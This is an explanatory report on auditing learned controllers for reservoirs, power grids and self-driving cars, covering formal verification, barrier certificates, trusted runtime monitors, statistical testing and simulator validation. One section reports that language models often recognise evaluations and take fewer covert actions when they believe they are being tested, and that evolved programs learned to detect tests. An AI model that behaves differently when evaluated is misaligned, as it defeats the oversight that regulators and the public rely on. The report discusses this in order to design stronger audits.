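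Results on the harder problems varied widely. In one, a quadrotor drone described by 12 variables has to climb to a set height and stay there. The tool CORA took 33 seconds to prove that it does. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops, took 3,466 seconds and had to divide the starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could not prove it for the full range of starting positions and speeds, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct. It succeeded only after its developers made that range a hundred times narrower. No tool solved a spacecraft-docking problem with just four variables. CORA's calculated range grew uncontrollably while the simulated spacecraft remained stable, a larger version of the false alarm in the reservoir example.

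The way a company trains its controller also greatly affects how long this checking takes. On the task of steering a robot around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to check an ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to check one trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points. A regulator could reasonably ask for such training before a supplier starts work.

None of the networks in the competition had more than about a thousand neurons, and none of the proofs had to cover more than 40 seconds of operation. Tools of this kind might suit one reservoir or the local controller of one generator, but they are far from handling a national grid. A reservoir also has to stay safe for decades, and covering a longer period is difficult in itself. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, gives errors that compound from step to step as the reason proofs are restricted to finite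 periods.

### A boundary the system cannot cross

A barrier certificate can cover an unlimited period. It is a function *B* that gives every state a number, chosen so that the states with *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 form a region the system never leaves. For a system that moves in steps, *B* has to meet three conditions:

- *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- *B*(*x*) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 now, then *B* ≤ 0 at the next step, whatever the disturbance.

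For a system that moves continuously, *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2025) replaces the third condition with the requirement that *B* is falling wherever it equals zero. The system then can't cross the boundary, because the motion leads back inside at every point on it.

For the reservoir, let *B*(*x*) = *x* − 9.5 and suppose the level starts at 9 or below. The first condition holds because *B* is at most −0.5 at the start, and the second because *B* is at least 0.5 at any unsafe level. The third requires a fact about the network, namely that it releases at least 0.6 whenever the level is between 9 and 9.5. This is a limit on a single output, so an ordinary verifier can prove it. There are then two cases:

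- Below 9, the network may release nothing, but the next level is still below 9 + 0.5 = 9.5.
- Between 9 and 9.5, the next level is at most 9.5 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 9.4.

In both cases the level remains at or below 9.5, so the same argument applies to every later step. *Vancomycert* describes a method called VerSAILLE that divides the work in the same way for aircraft collision avoidance. Engineers first prove which actions keep the aircraft safe indefinitely, then prove that the network chooses only those actions.

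Checking a barrier certificate is easier than finding one. The checker only has to consider one step from each state, while whoever looks for the certificate has to guess where the boundary lies. If an engineer had tried 9.2 instead of 9.5, the third condition would have failed, since a level of 8.9 with no release and an inflow of 0.5 leads to 9.4. The reservoir would have been just as safe, but this boundary would not have proved it. With a dozen variables, the boundary is a surface of unknown shape, which is much harder to guess.

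### Checking the assumptions

The proof guarantees safety only if its assumption about the inflow is true. If a storm brings 0.8 per step and the release stays at 0.6, the level rises from 9.5 to 9.7, 9.9 and then 10.1, passing the unsafe level in three steps even though the mathematics is correct. A computer can check the algebra, so an auditor should spend more time on where the figure of 0.5 came from. The auditor should check how many years of records support it, whether they include the worst known flood, and whether a dam upstream could release more.

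The auditor can also ask the company to repeat the proof for an inflow of 0.8. The same boundary works if the network releases at least 0.8 whenever the level is between 8.7 and 9.5. But a network that does this starts emptying the reservoir earlier, which leaves less water for a dry summer. Setting the inflow limit therefore partly means weighing the risk of flood against the risk of drought, and the regulator should approve the limit openly.

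The proof must also allow for measurement error. Suppose the gauge can read 0.1 too low. At a true level of 9.05 it might show 8.95, the network might release nothing, and the next level could be 9.55, which is above the boundary that the level was supposed never to cross. The company can fix this by proving that the network releases at least the required minimum for every reading from 8.9 upwards. The proof also has to use the amount of water that actually leaves the gates, which may be less than the commanded release if a gate sticks.

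Assumptions about people can be just as decisive. In one of the competition's problems, networks advise a descending pilot whose aircraft is about 130 feet above another. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft avoid a near-collision if the pilot always chooses the middle of the accelerations that the advice permits. Both tools found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration. A company could truthfully report the proof of safety without mentioning the violation.

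### Certificates found by computer

Finding a certificate is the hard part, so researchers increasingly use machine learning to do it. Edwards and colleagues train a small neural network as *B*. A solver then searches for any state that breaks one of the conditions. If it finds one, the program adds that state and others near it to the training data and retrains the network. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid even if the training was unreliable.

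Edwards and colleagues tested their program, Fossil 2.0, on systems with two to eight variables, running each test ten times from different random starting points. On a safety problem with two variables, all ten runs succeeded, in 3.4 seconds on average. With eight variables, seven runs succeeded, in 52 seconds on average. An auditor can't treat an unsuccessful run as evidence that the system is either safe or unsafe. The researchers acknowledge that solvers of this type perform poorly on larger systems. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) presents a check that can also prove a certificate false, which helps an auditor distinguish a bad certificate from an inconclusive search.

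Language models can now propose certificates too. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model writes the certificate as a formula. Solvers then try to prove each condition, and an AI agent uses the proof language Lean to attempt any that remain unproved. In one example, the system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). The model proposed a control rule and a circle of radius 1 around the origin as the boundary. Solvers quickly confirmed that the rule stays within the control limits, that the starting states are inside the circle and that the unsafe ones are outside. The last condition was that motion on the circle always leads inwards. The only suitable solver ran out of time on it, but the agent proved it in Lean on the third attempt.

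The method produced verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems, including 22 that solvers alone could not have confirmed. An auditor does not have to trust the language model, because a small program at the core of Lean checks every step of the proofs. But only 25 of the problems have five or more variables, and the researchers had to construct or enlarge most of those because the literature contained so few.

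Much larger systems can be certified as safe if they have a helpful structure. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Rival methods ran out of memory or did not reach an answer on systems this large. Their method needs only a simulator, not the system's equations, and under mild conditions the number of simulator queries grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

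The method works for monotone systems, in which a higher state or a larger disturbance now never leads to a lower state later. The highest values in a range then give the worst case, so there is no need to test the values in between. The reservoir is monotone if the network releases everything above 8.4, but not if it releases nothing below 9 and exactly 0.6 from 9 upwards. In the second case, with an inflow of 0.5, a level of 8.99 leads to 9.49, while a level of 9 leads to 8.9. Alavi and colleagues assume that engineers know from the physics whether a system is monotone. That is not enough for a learned controller, because the network can make the system non-monotone, so an auditor should ask for evidence that it has not. The simulator's accuracy also limits the accuracy of the certificate.

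Researchers have begun to apply barrier certificates to power grids, for example to filter a learned controller's actions so that frequency and voltage stay within limits. *Power System CBFs* (2026) cautions that certificates learned from data introduce approximation gaps. A certificate that a company has trained but not verified may be correct, but it does not prove that the system is safe.

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, show how far a learned certificate can be from a proof, and how to improve it. They started with a learned controller and certificate for a delivery drone that flies among 1,024 others. The drone was clear of the unsafe states 94.0 per cent of the time, but the certificate met its condition on change over time only 45 per cent of the time. They ran the system, recorded every state that broke a condition,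 and retrained both networks on those states. This raised the drone's time clear of the unsafe states to 99.1 per cent. Retraining only on states that were already unsafe raised it to 96.6 per cent, so the flawed certificate still gave useful early warning.

But the repaired certificate still failed its condition about 9 per cent of the time, and Yu and colleagues offer no guarantee for the result. A reservoir that was safe 99.1 per cent of the time would spend more than three days a year at unsafe levels. A regulator should welcome repair as a way to improve a controller but should not accept it in place of verification.

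### A monitor that can overrule the network

Engineers can also keep the reservoir safe without proving anything about the network, by putting a simple, trusted monitor between the network and the gates. This is called runtime assurance, and its best-known design is Simplex. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, describes Simplex as a complex controller running in parallel with a simple, carefully checked one. The designers identify a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The complex controller operates the system inside this region, and the simple one takes over at its edge. Similarly, the Boeing 777 has a secondary controller, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

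For the reservoir, the recovery region is every level up to 9.5, and the simple controller always releases 0.6. Before each release, the monitor checks whether

*x* + 0.5 − *u* ≤ 9.5.

The monitor allows the network's proposed release if the level could not pass 9.5 as a result. Otherwise, it has the gates release 0.6. For example, if the network proposes releasing 0.2 when the level is 9.3, the level could rise to 9.6, so the monitor overrides the proposal and the level ends no higher than 9.2. The level can never pass 9.5, regardless of what the network proposes.

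This makes a strong case for auditing the monitor instead of the network. The check is one line of arithmetic, so a regulator can publish it and a resident can follow it. The auditor does not need the network's weights, and the company can retrain the network without invalidating the proof. Even a hidden backdoor in the network could not push the level above 9.5. Strawn and Sokol (2023), in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots*, see a similar advantage for regulators in safety guarantees that engineers add to a system, because these need not reveal its design details. The audit must still cover the gauge, the gates, the inflow limit and the separation that prevents the network from bypassing the monitor.

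### Making the controller supply the evidence

A one-line monitor is possible because a gauge measures the level directly, but a self-driving car has no instrument that directly measures whether the road is clear. Chow and colleagues want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, intervenes only when necessary and prevents accidents in a wide range of conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor for a car can't meet all three requirements, because distinguishing snowflakes from a motorcycle takes software too complex to verify.

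Their alternative, certified control, requires the complex controller to submit a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings that support the action. The sensors sign their readings digitally, so the controller can select readings but can't forge them. To justify continuing straight ahead, the controller submits points from a laser scanner, each of which shows that the beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor checks that the points cover the whole lane and leave no wide gaps.

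The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow. The controller discarded the points that came from confetti, the remaining points still covered the lane, and the monitor let the car proceed. They then made the controller wrongly discard points from thin plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. This left gaps in the evidence, and the monitor stopped the car. The monitor took 82 lines of code and the controller 2,231. The size of the permitted gap is a safety decision, since one setting would rule out a car in the lane at the stopping distance for 70 miles per hour, but not a motorcycle.

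The same idea would make the reservoir's monitor less wasteful. Suppose the network again proposes releasing 0.2 at a level of 9.3, but submits signed readings from the rivers upstream showing that at most 0.3 can arrive in the next step. The monitor calculates 9.3 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 9.4 and allows the release. It must require a reading from every river, or the controller could leave out a river in flood. An auditor would have to check the list of required readings, and whether rain could add water that no gauge records.

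On a power grid, the controller could submit the voltages that its proposed dispatch would produce. Calculating them requires repeated approximation, but the monitor could check them by substituting them into the grid's equations once.

### Where a trusted monitor falls short

Runtime assurance depends on having a safe fallback, and there may not be one. If silt limits the reservoir's gates to a release of 0.4, an inflow of 0.5 raises the level by 0.1 per step even with the gates fully open. No starting level is then safe indefinitely, whatever the monitor does. Braking is usually a workable fallback for a car, but a power grid has to keep running while its operators decide what to do. An auditor should ask for proof that the fallback works from every state in which it might take over, including states with broken equipment.

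Frequent overrides also reduce performance. In the first example, the monitor released 0.6 instead of the 0.2 the network had proposed, because it assumed the worst inflow. If no storm came, the reservoir lost 0.4 unnecessarily, and ten such overrides in a season would waste two-fifths of its capacity. A fallback that released only the 0.3 needed to satisfy the check would waste less. An operator that loses water or money has a reason to switch the monitor off or loosen its limits, so the regulator should require approval for any such change and a log of every override.

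The most serious limit for a public audit is that a safe action can still be unfair. The reservoir's monitor checks how much water leaves, not which districts receive it. Similarly, a monitor that checks only a grid's physical limits would let a network put the whole shortage on Centre. The regulator can add a rule for dividing shortages to the monitor, but a rule that rotates cuts works only if the monitor also has a trustworthy record of earlier cuts.

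The fallback also allocates power. If it always disconnects the same block of customers, every override cuts their power, and a network that often triggers overrides will harm them without ever ordering a cut. Auditing only the monitor can be enough to show that the reservoir will not overflow or that a line will not overload, but to find out who loses power, the auditor also has to examine the fallback and the choices the monitor leaves to the network.

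## Certifying by simulation and trial operation

No one can yet prove closed-loop safety for a national grid, so a regulator who approves a learned controller for one will depend heavily on tests. The company can run the controller in a simulator, then try it on the real grid under supervision, and count the failures. But critical systems are supposed to fail so rarely that even a perfect test record is only weak evidence that the controller is safe enough.

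### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose a controller breaks its specification with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. A controller with a failure rate above this bound would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of recording no failures. The table applies the bound to the four safety integrity levels of IEC 61508.

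| Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 |

A maker of small devices could run a thousand copies at once, but a country has only one national grid. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the third level would take 47 million hours. If the company repairs the fault, the count of hours restarts from zero, because the repaired controller is a different one.

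The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made this argument well known in 1993 with *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. They also examined whether engineers could repair bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

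Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees ten years without a failure should give only even odds of another ten years without one. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the paper was prompted by a requirement for some critical systems to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top level while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

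### Ways around the limit

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that make decisions slowly in service but can run quickly in a test. A flight computer handles at least ten inputs a second, so a test cannot run it much faster. A grid operator dispatches every five minutes, so 30 million hours of operation contain only 360 million decisions. At the speed Klamkin and colleagues reported for their dispatch networks, a network would make them all in 16 minutes. The conventional solver would need another 12 days to compute the correct answers for comparison.

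That reduces 3,400 years to less than a fortnight, but only if somebody can supply 360 million independent, realistic inputs. A year of operation contains 105,120 five-minute intervals, and most closely resemble the one before. The company would have to generate the remaining inputs from a model of demand, weather and breakdowns, and the bound would be only as good as that model. The calculation also treats each decision separately, whereas a closed-loop test would take longer because it has to simulate the grid's response as well.

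Another approach is to require less reliability from the network and back it up with a trusted monitor. Multiplying the two failure rates gives the chance that both fail only if the network and the monitor fail independently. Butler and Finelli found that nobody could justify this assumption even for programs that separate teams had written. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way to avoid it if the monitor is simple enough that it may have no faults. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error in one out of every 1,000 emergencies, and experts see a 1 per cent chance that the monitor contains any fault. The chance that both fail in an emergency is then at most one in 100,000, because whether the monitor contains a fault is settled before the emergency begins. But this figure averages over the experts' doubt. If the monitor does contain a fault, the real risk could be as high as one in 1,000.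 The 1 per cent is also a judgement that an auditor should question.

Testers can also count near misses, which are more common than accidents. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. In the study, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. On Britain's grid, a comparable near miss would be a dip in frequency that breaks the operational limit but not the statutory one. Near misses are useful evidence about failures that build up gradually, but a backdoor or a rare software bug might cause a blackout without any near misses first.

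### Searching for rare failures

Importance sampling is a way to make rare events common in a simulator and then correct the count. Suppose station B in the two-station grid fails in one hour out of 10,000, and the controller mishandles one in 100 of these failures. That is one mishandled failure per million hours, so an ordinary simulation would need about 50 million hours to produce 50 of them. With importance sampling, the tester does the following:

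1. Write down the real probability that B fails in a given hour, 1/10,000.
2. Replace it with a much higher one, such as 1/2, and simulate 10,000 hours. B now fails in about 5,000 of them, and the controller mishandles about 50.
3. Give each mishandled failure a weight equal to the real probability divided by the artificial one, which is 1/5,000.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of hours. The total is 50/5,000 = 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 gives one in a million.

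Testers can get the right answer with about a five-thousandth of the simulation by making dangerous events more frequent. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques* (2017), Zhao, Lam and colleagues simulated human drivers cutting in front of a self-driving car, and made dangerous cut-ins much more common than they really are. Each simulated mile exposed the car to as much danger as 2,000 to 20,000 miles of ordinary driving. Their estimate assumes that lane changes recorded in a Michigan field study represent the drivers the car will meet, and that the real car would react like the modelled one. It covers only frontal collisions after a cut-in.

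Errors in the assumed probabilities carry over into the estimate. If B really fails once in 1,000 hours, the estimate is ten times too low, however many hours the tester simulates. The method can also miss a danger that the tester did not think to make more frequent in the simulation. Suppose station A also fails once in 10,000 hours, and the controller mishandles half of those failures. The true rate is then 51 per million hours. If the tester leaves A's failures at their real frequency, there is a 61 per cent chance that 10,000 simulated hours include no mishandled failure of A. The tester would then report about one per million hours.

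Adaptive stress testing automates the search for dangerous combinations of events. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues described it in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015) and applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. A second program controls all the chance events in the simulator, such as breakdowns and forecasting errors. At each step it chooses an event, the controller responds, and the simulator calculates the new state. The program learns from a penalty for each event it chooses and a large reward whenever the controller breaks a rule. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the event's probability, so it is larger for less likely events.

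Probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add. Of the sequences that cause a failure, the one with the smallest total penalty is therefore the most probable. In the two-station grid, if both stations fail in the same hour, the penalty is 9.2 + 9.2 = 18.4. If B fails during an hour with a bad demand forecast, which happens one time in 50, the penalty is 9.2 + 3.9 = 13.1. If both combinations cause a blackout, the program learns to choose the second, which is also the one engineers should fix first.

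Searching for failures gives engineers specific cases to study, but it doesn't give a failure rate. A search that finds nothing may have missed failures because it was poorly done. If there is a proven limit on how large a violation can be, it also limits how bad the missed cases can be.

### Errors in the simulator

Every simulator leaves things out, and some omissions matter. In August 2016 a wildfire in California caused faults on transmission lines, and about 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped supplying the grid. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, found in *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) that many of the inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, had misread a brief distortion as a severe fall in frequency and disconnected. A simulator that represents an inverter as a plain source of power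 can't reproduce this, so a controller could pass every test with simulated line faults and still be unprepared for a real one.

Engineers measure a simulator's error by replaying a recorded disturbance and comparing the result with the instrument readings. The best-known case of a simulator failing this test followed the blackout of 10 August 1996, which cut power to about 7.5 million customers in western North America. Instruments had recorded growing oscillations, but when Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) replayed the event with the standard planning models, the oscillations died away. The researchers had to correct several parts of the model before it reproduced the blackout.

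A regulator can turn such comparisons into a rule. Suppose a simulator predicts that the frequency will fall to 49.62 Hz after B fails, which is 0.12 Hz above Britain's statutory limit. If replays of past disturbances show that the simulator is sometimes too optimistic by 0.15 Hz, the frequency could still fall below the limit. The regulator could require companies to subtract the largest such error from every simulated margin. The replays should use disturbances that were not used to tune the simulator, because engineers can often make a model fit one event by adjusting the wrong part of it.

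Training can also produce a learned controller that relies on the simulator's errors. Suppose demand is 90 MW. Station A can supply all of it for $1,800 an hour, while 50 MW from A and 40 MW from B cost $3,000. A common fault limits A to 50 MW. In the simulator, B can jump from 0 to 40 MW instantly, but the real station can add only 10 MW a minute. Training will favour leaving B off, since this saves $1,200 an hour and never causes a simulated shortage. On the real grid, the first such fault would leave customers short of power for four minutes.

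If the company then runs its certification tests in the same simulator, the controller will pass, even over 30 million simulated hours, because every hour contains the same error. A simulator that has matched years of human operation might still contain this error if the operators always kept B running, because the historical data would not expose it, as in the motorway experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues. The company should therefore also check the simulator in the states that the trained controller tends to visit.

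ISO, the international standards body, is preparing a standard for assessing the virtual environments that developers use to test automated driving. The standard does not cover how to validate individual models, such as those of sensors and vehicle dynamics. A grid regulator that adopted it would still need its own requirements for models of power stations, inverters and demand.

### The rules for self-driving cars

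Vehicle regulators have the most developed system for combining simulated and real evidence. On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) established a global technical regulation for automated driving systems (ADS). Twelve parties voted for it, including China, the EU and the United States, and three abstained, according to the session report in UNECE's *ADS* (2026). The regulation does not bind drivers or manufacturers by itself. Each country is expected to start bringing it into national law, and must explain why if it decides it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

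A parallel text, UN Regulation 185, belongs to a treaty under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It was still a draft in early December 2026. According to the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July 2026.

Both texts require the manufacturer to present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the evidence must come from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (2026) notes that no single method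 is sufficient.

Combining simulation, track tests and road trials makes sense because the methods have different weaknesses. A simulator can run millions of cases but may be wrong. On a track, engineers can repeat a few dangerous manoeuvres with a real car. They can then measure the simulator's error by running the same manoeuvres in it and comparing the results. Road trials are slow and rarely produce an emergency, but they expose the car to situations that nobody thought of simulating. Manufacturers must also show that their virtual tools are credible. An amendment that became part of the global regulation, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), requires them to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

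The rules leave much to the assessor's judgement. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records a co-chair of the working group that drafted the rules as saying that they rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. So two national authorities could reach different verdicts on the same car. Guidance on interpretation should help, but the forum will not vote on it before March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

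An important question for an audit is how much the manufacturer should know about the authority's own tests. In April 2026 the European Commission's *ADS* (2026) proposed guidance under which assessors could choose scenarios inside the operating domain, at its edge or beyond it. Under another proposal, SAE's *ADS* (2026), assessors could identify scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence, and would then tell the manufacturer and ask for more evidence under agreed protocols. This helps prevent unrealistic tests but also gives the manufacturer a chance to prepare the car for those scenarios.

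By October 2026 governments were already listing gaps in the new rules. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a British paper that found requirements with no provision for assessing them. A Japanese paper raised the concern that when a single AI model does the whole driving task, investigators may be unable to reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident.

A grid regulator could adopt the safety case and the rules on virtual tools, but a national grid has no equivalent of a test track. The closest substitutes are connecting the real controller and some real equipment, such as relays, to a simulated grid, or testing on the small network of an island or a campus. These tests can expose delays and faulty connections, but they cannot show how thousands of power stations and millions of customers would respond.

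### Controllers that behave differently under test

Certifying by simulation and trial operation assumes that the controller behaves the same way in tests as in service. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of selling about 482,000 diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software monitored the steering wheel, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In the laboratory, the car stands on rollers and follows a published speed schedule, and nobody turns the steering wheel. When the readings fitted this pattern, the software switched on the full emissions controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

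Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. More laboratory tests would not have exposed it. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions for more than a year. It admitted the truth only when regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesel models.

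A dishonest supplier could do the same with a grid controller. Simulated measurements often lack the noise and gaps of real ones, and a few lines of code could detect this. An auditor can make the deception harder by reading the code around the network and sending test data through the same connection as live data, with realistic noise. The auditor can also rerun the controller on inputs from the operator's logs. If its outputs differ from those it gave in service, it must be using either information missing from the log, such as the time, or deliberate randomness. The company should have to explain either one.

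Large language models can recognise tests without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while a group of people scored 0.92. Much more capable models have come out since. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found that believing they were being evaluated made the models they studied take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. If an operator uses a language model to recommend load shedding, a good record in obvious tests may therefore overstate how well the model will behave in a real shortage.

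There appears to be no published case of a small control network learning by itself to recognise a safety test. Such cases are probably rare, partly because training would have to reward the network for acting differently in tests and in service. A dispatch network that trains only in a simulator and then stays fixed never receives such a reward. But small size alone does not prevent the behaviour. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with tiny self-copying programs. The researcher, Charles Ofria, tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied themselves faster than their ancestors. The programs evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying themselves until the test ended.

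A company that selects networks by their test results applies a milder form of the same pressure. Suppose it trains 100 networks with the same defect, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing the regulator's test by luck. About five will pass, and the company can submit one of them in good faith. The regulator should therefore ask how many networks the company tried, and use test cases that the company did not use to select the network.

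### Tests that a company cannot prepare for

The regulator should hold its own collection of scenarios and keep them secret until the test, because a company that has seen a scenario can train on it. After the test, the company should have a right to challenge a scenario before an independent engineer on the grounds that it is physically impossible or outside the operating domain. Once the company has seen a scenario, the regulator could publish it and write a new one. Publishing it would also give residents an example of what the controller faced.

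At least some of the tests should run in a simulator that the controller was not trained on. In the earlier example, a simulator in which B can add only 10 MW a minute would reveal the four-minute shortage. A separate team should build this simulator from the equipment's records, because a renamed copy of the company's simulator would contain the same errors. Small states might share the cost, since much of the software would be the same for every grid. Where the two simulators give different results, engineers should check field data or test the equipment to find out which is right, rather than average the results.

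Companies should also publish what they tested and what failed. A company could report ten million simulated hours that all covered easy conditions. A more useful report would divide the operating domain by level of demand, season and equipment out of service, and give the number of tests and failures in each part. The European grid model has 16,049 lines, which make about 129 million possible pairs of failed lines. No company will test every pair at every level of demand, so each should explain how it chose which to test. The report should include failures that the company later fixed, because they show where the controller was weak. The regulator can withhold details that would help an attacker.

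The last step before giving the controller any power is shadow operation, in which it receives live data and makes decisions that nobody carries out. This avoids most errors in simulated inputs, and an auditor can compare the controller's decisions with the operators'. A year without a violation covers 105,120 five-minute decisions, but these are not independent. If they were, the upper bound on the violation rate would be about one in 35,000 decisions. If each day instead amounts to one independent trial, the bound is 0.8 per cent of days.

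Shadow operation also leaves out the effects of the controller's own decisions. The reservoir network that always releases 0.4 would look harmless while human operators kept the level near 8. The level would start to climb only once the network controlled the gates. The operator should therefore follow shadow operation with a period of limited authority, for example by letting a dispatch network change station B's output by no more than 5 MW while a trusted monitor checks every instruction.

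Neither stage will provide much evidence about load shedding, because shortages are rare. If the controller handled 20 real shortages correctly, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 14 per cent per shortage. For these decisions, a regulator should have the company replay every shortage on record, run scenarios the regulator has kept secret, and keep a person in charge of the final order.

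## Checking one allocation with a proof of near-optimality

Tests estimate how often a controller goes wrong. For economic dispatch, an auditor can also check a single decision after the controller has made it, by proving that no other dispatch could have cost much less. Anyone who has the demand, the stations' limits and costs, and a price for electricity can do or repeat this check without the network's weights or a solver.

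### Why any price gives a floor

When both stations in the two-station grid are working and demand is 150 MW, the cheapest dispatch is 100 MW from A and 50 MW from B, which costs $4,500 an hour. If a network proposes 95 MW from A and 55 MW from B, the cost is $4,650 an hour. The auditor does not know the minimum cost and wants to know how much more than the minimum this could be.

Imagine that the grid pays both stations $48 per megawatt-hour. For 150 MW it pays 48 × 150 = $7,200 an hour. Station A's costs are $20, so it makes $28 on every megawatt-hour and at most $2,800 an hour at full output. Station B's costs are $50, so it loses $2 on every megawatt-hour and can do no better than produce nothing. However the operator divides the output, the two stations receive $7,200 and make a profit of at most $2,800. Their costs are therefore at least

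48 × 150 − 28 × 100 = $4,400 an hour.

The network's dispatch costs $250 more than this floor, so its proved gap is 250/4,400, or 5.7 per cent. The true gap is 150/4,500, or 3.3 per cent. The proved gap cannot be smaller than the true gap, because the floor is never above the optimum. If the operator's tolerance is 2 per cent, the case goes to a conventional solver.

The argument works for any price, but some prices give higher floors. Prices of $40 and $60 both give a floor of $4,000. The best price is $50, which gives a floor of $4,500, exactly the cost of the optimal dispatch. A resident could find this price without a computer by listing the stations from cheapest to most expensive and adding up their capacities until they cover the demand. The best price is the cost of the last station needed.

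Mathematicians call this linear-programming duality. A linear programme that minimises *c*·*x* subject to *Ax* ≥ *b* has a partner, the dual, that maximises *b*·*y* subject to *A*ᵀ*y* = *c* and *y* ≥ 0. Here *x* is the dispatch and *y* contains a price for every limit. If *x* and *y* both meet their conditions, then

*c*·*x* = (*A*ᵀ*y*)·*x* = *y*·(*Ax*) ≥ *y*·*b*.

The cost of any permitted dispatch is on the left, and the floor is on the right. In the example, *y* includes the $48 price of electricity and a price of $28 for each megawatt of A's limit, which is the electricity price minus A's costs. *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization* (Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2024) proves that when every output has a finite upper and lower limit, a simple formula calculates these extra prices for any choice of the main ones and gives the highest floor that those main prices allow.

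A set of prices that proves a floor is called a certificate. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) points out that anyone can check a certificate independently of the solver that produced it. The auditor can round the main prices to whole dollars before starting, since the rounded prices also give a valid floor. Rounding is therefore much less of a problem here than in proofs about a network's weights.

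### Networks that predict a dispatch and its prices

The companion network that Klamkin and colleagues train alongside their dispatch network predicts a price for electricity and a price for each line, which makes 16,050 prices on the European grid model. Ordinary code repairs the dispatch and fills in the remaining prices, so both meet their conditions whatever the weights. Training tries to shrink the gap between the cost and the floor. When a new demand arrives, the program does the following:

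1. Predict a dispatch and a set of prices.
2. Calculate the cost of the dispatch, the floor and the proved gap.
3. If the gap is within the tolerance, return the dispatch.
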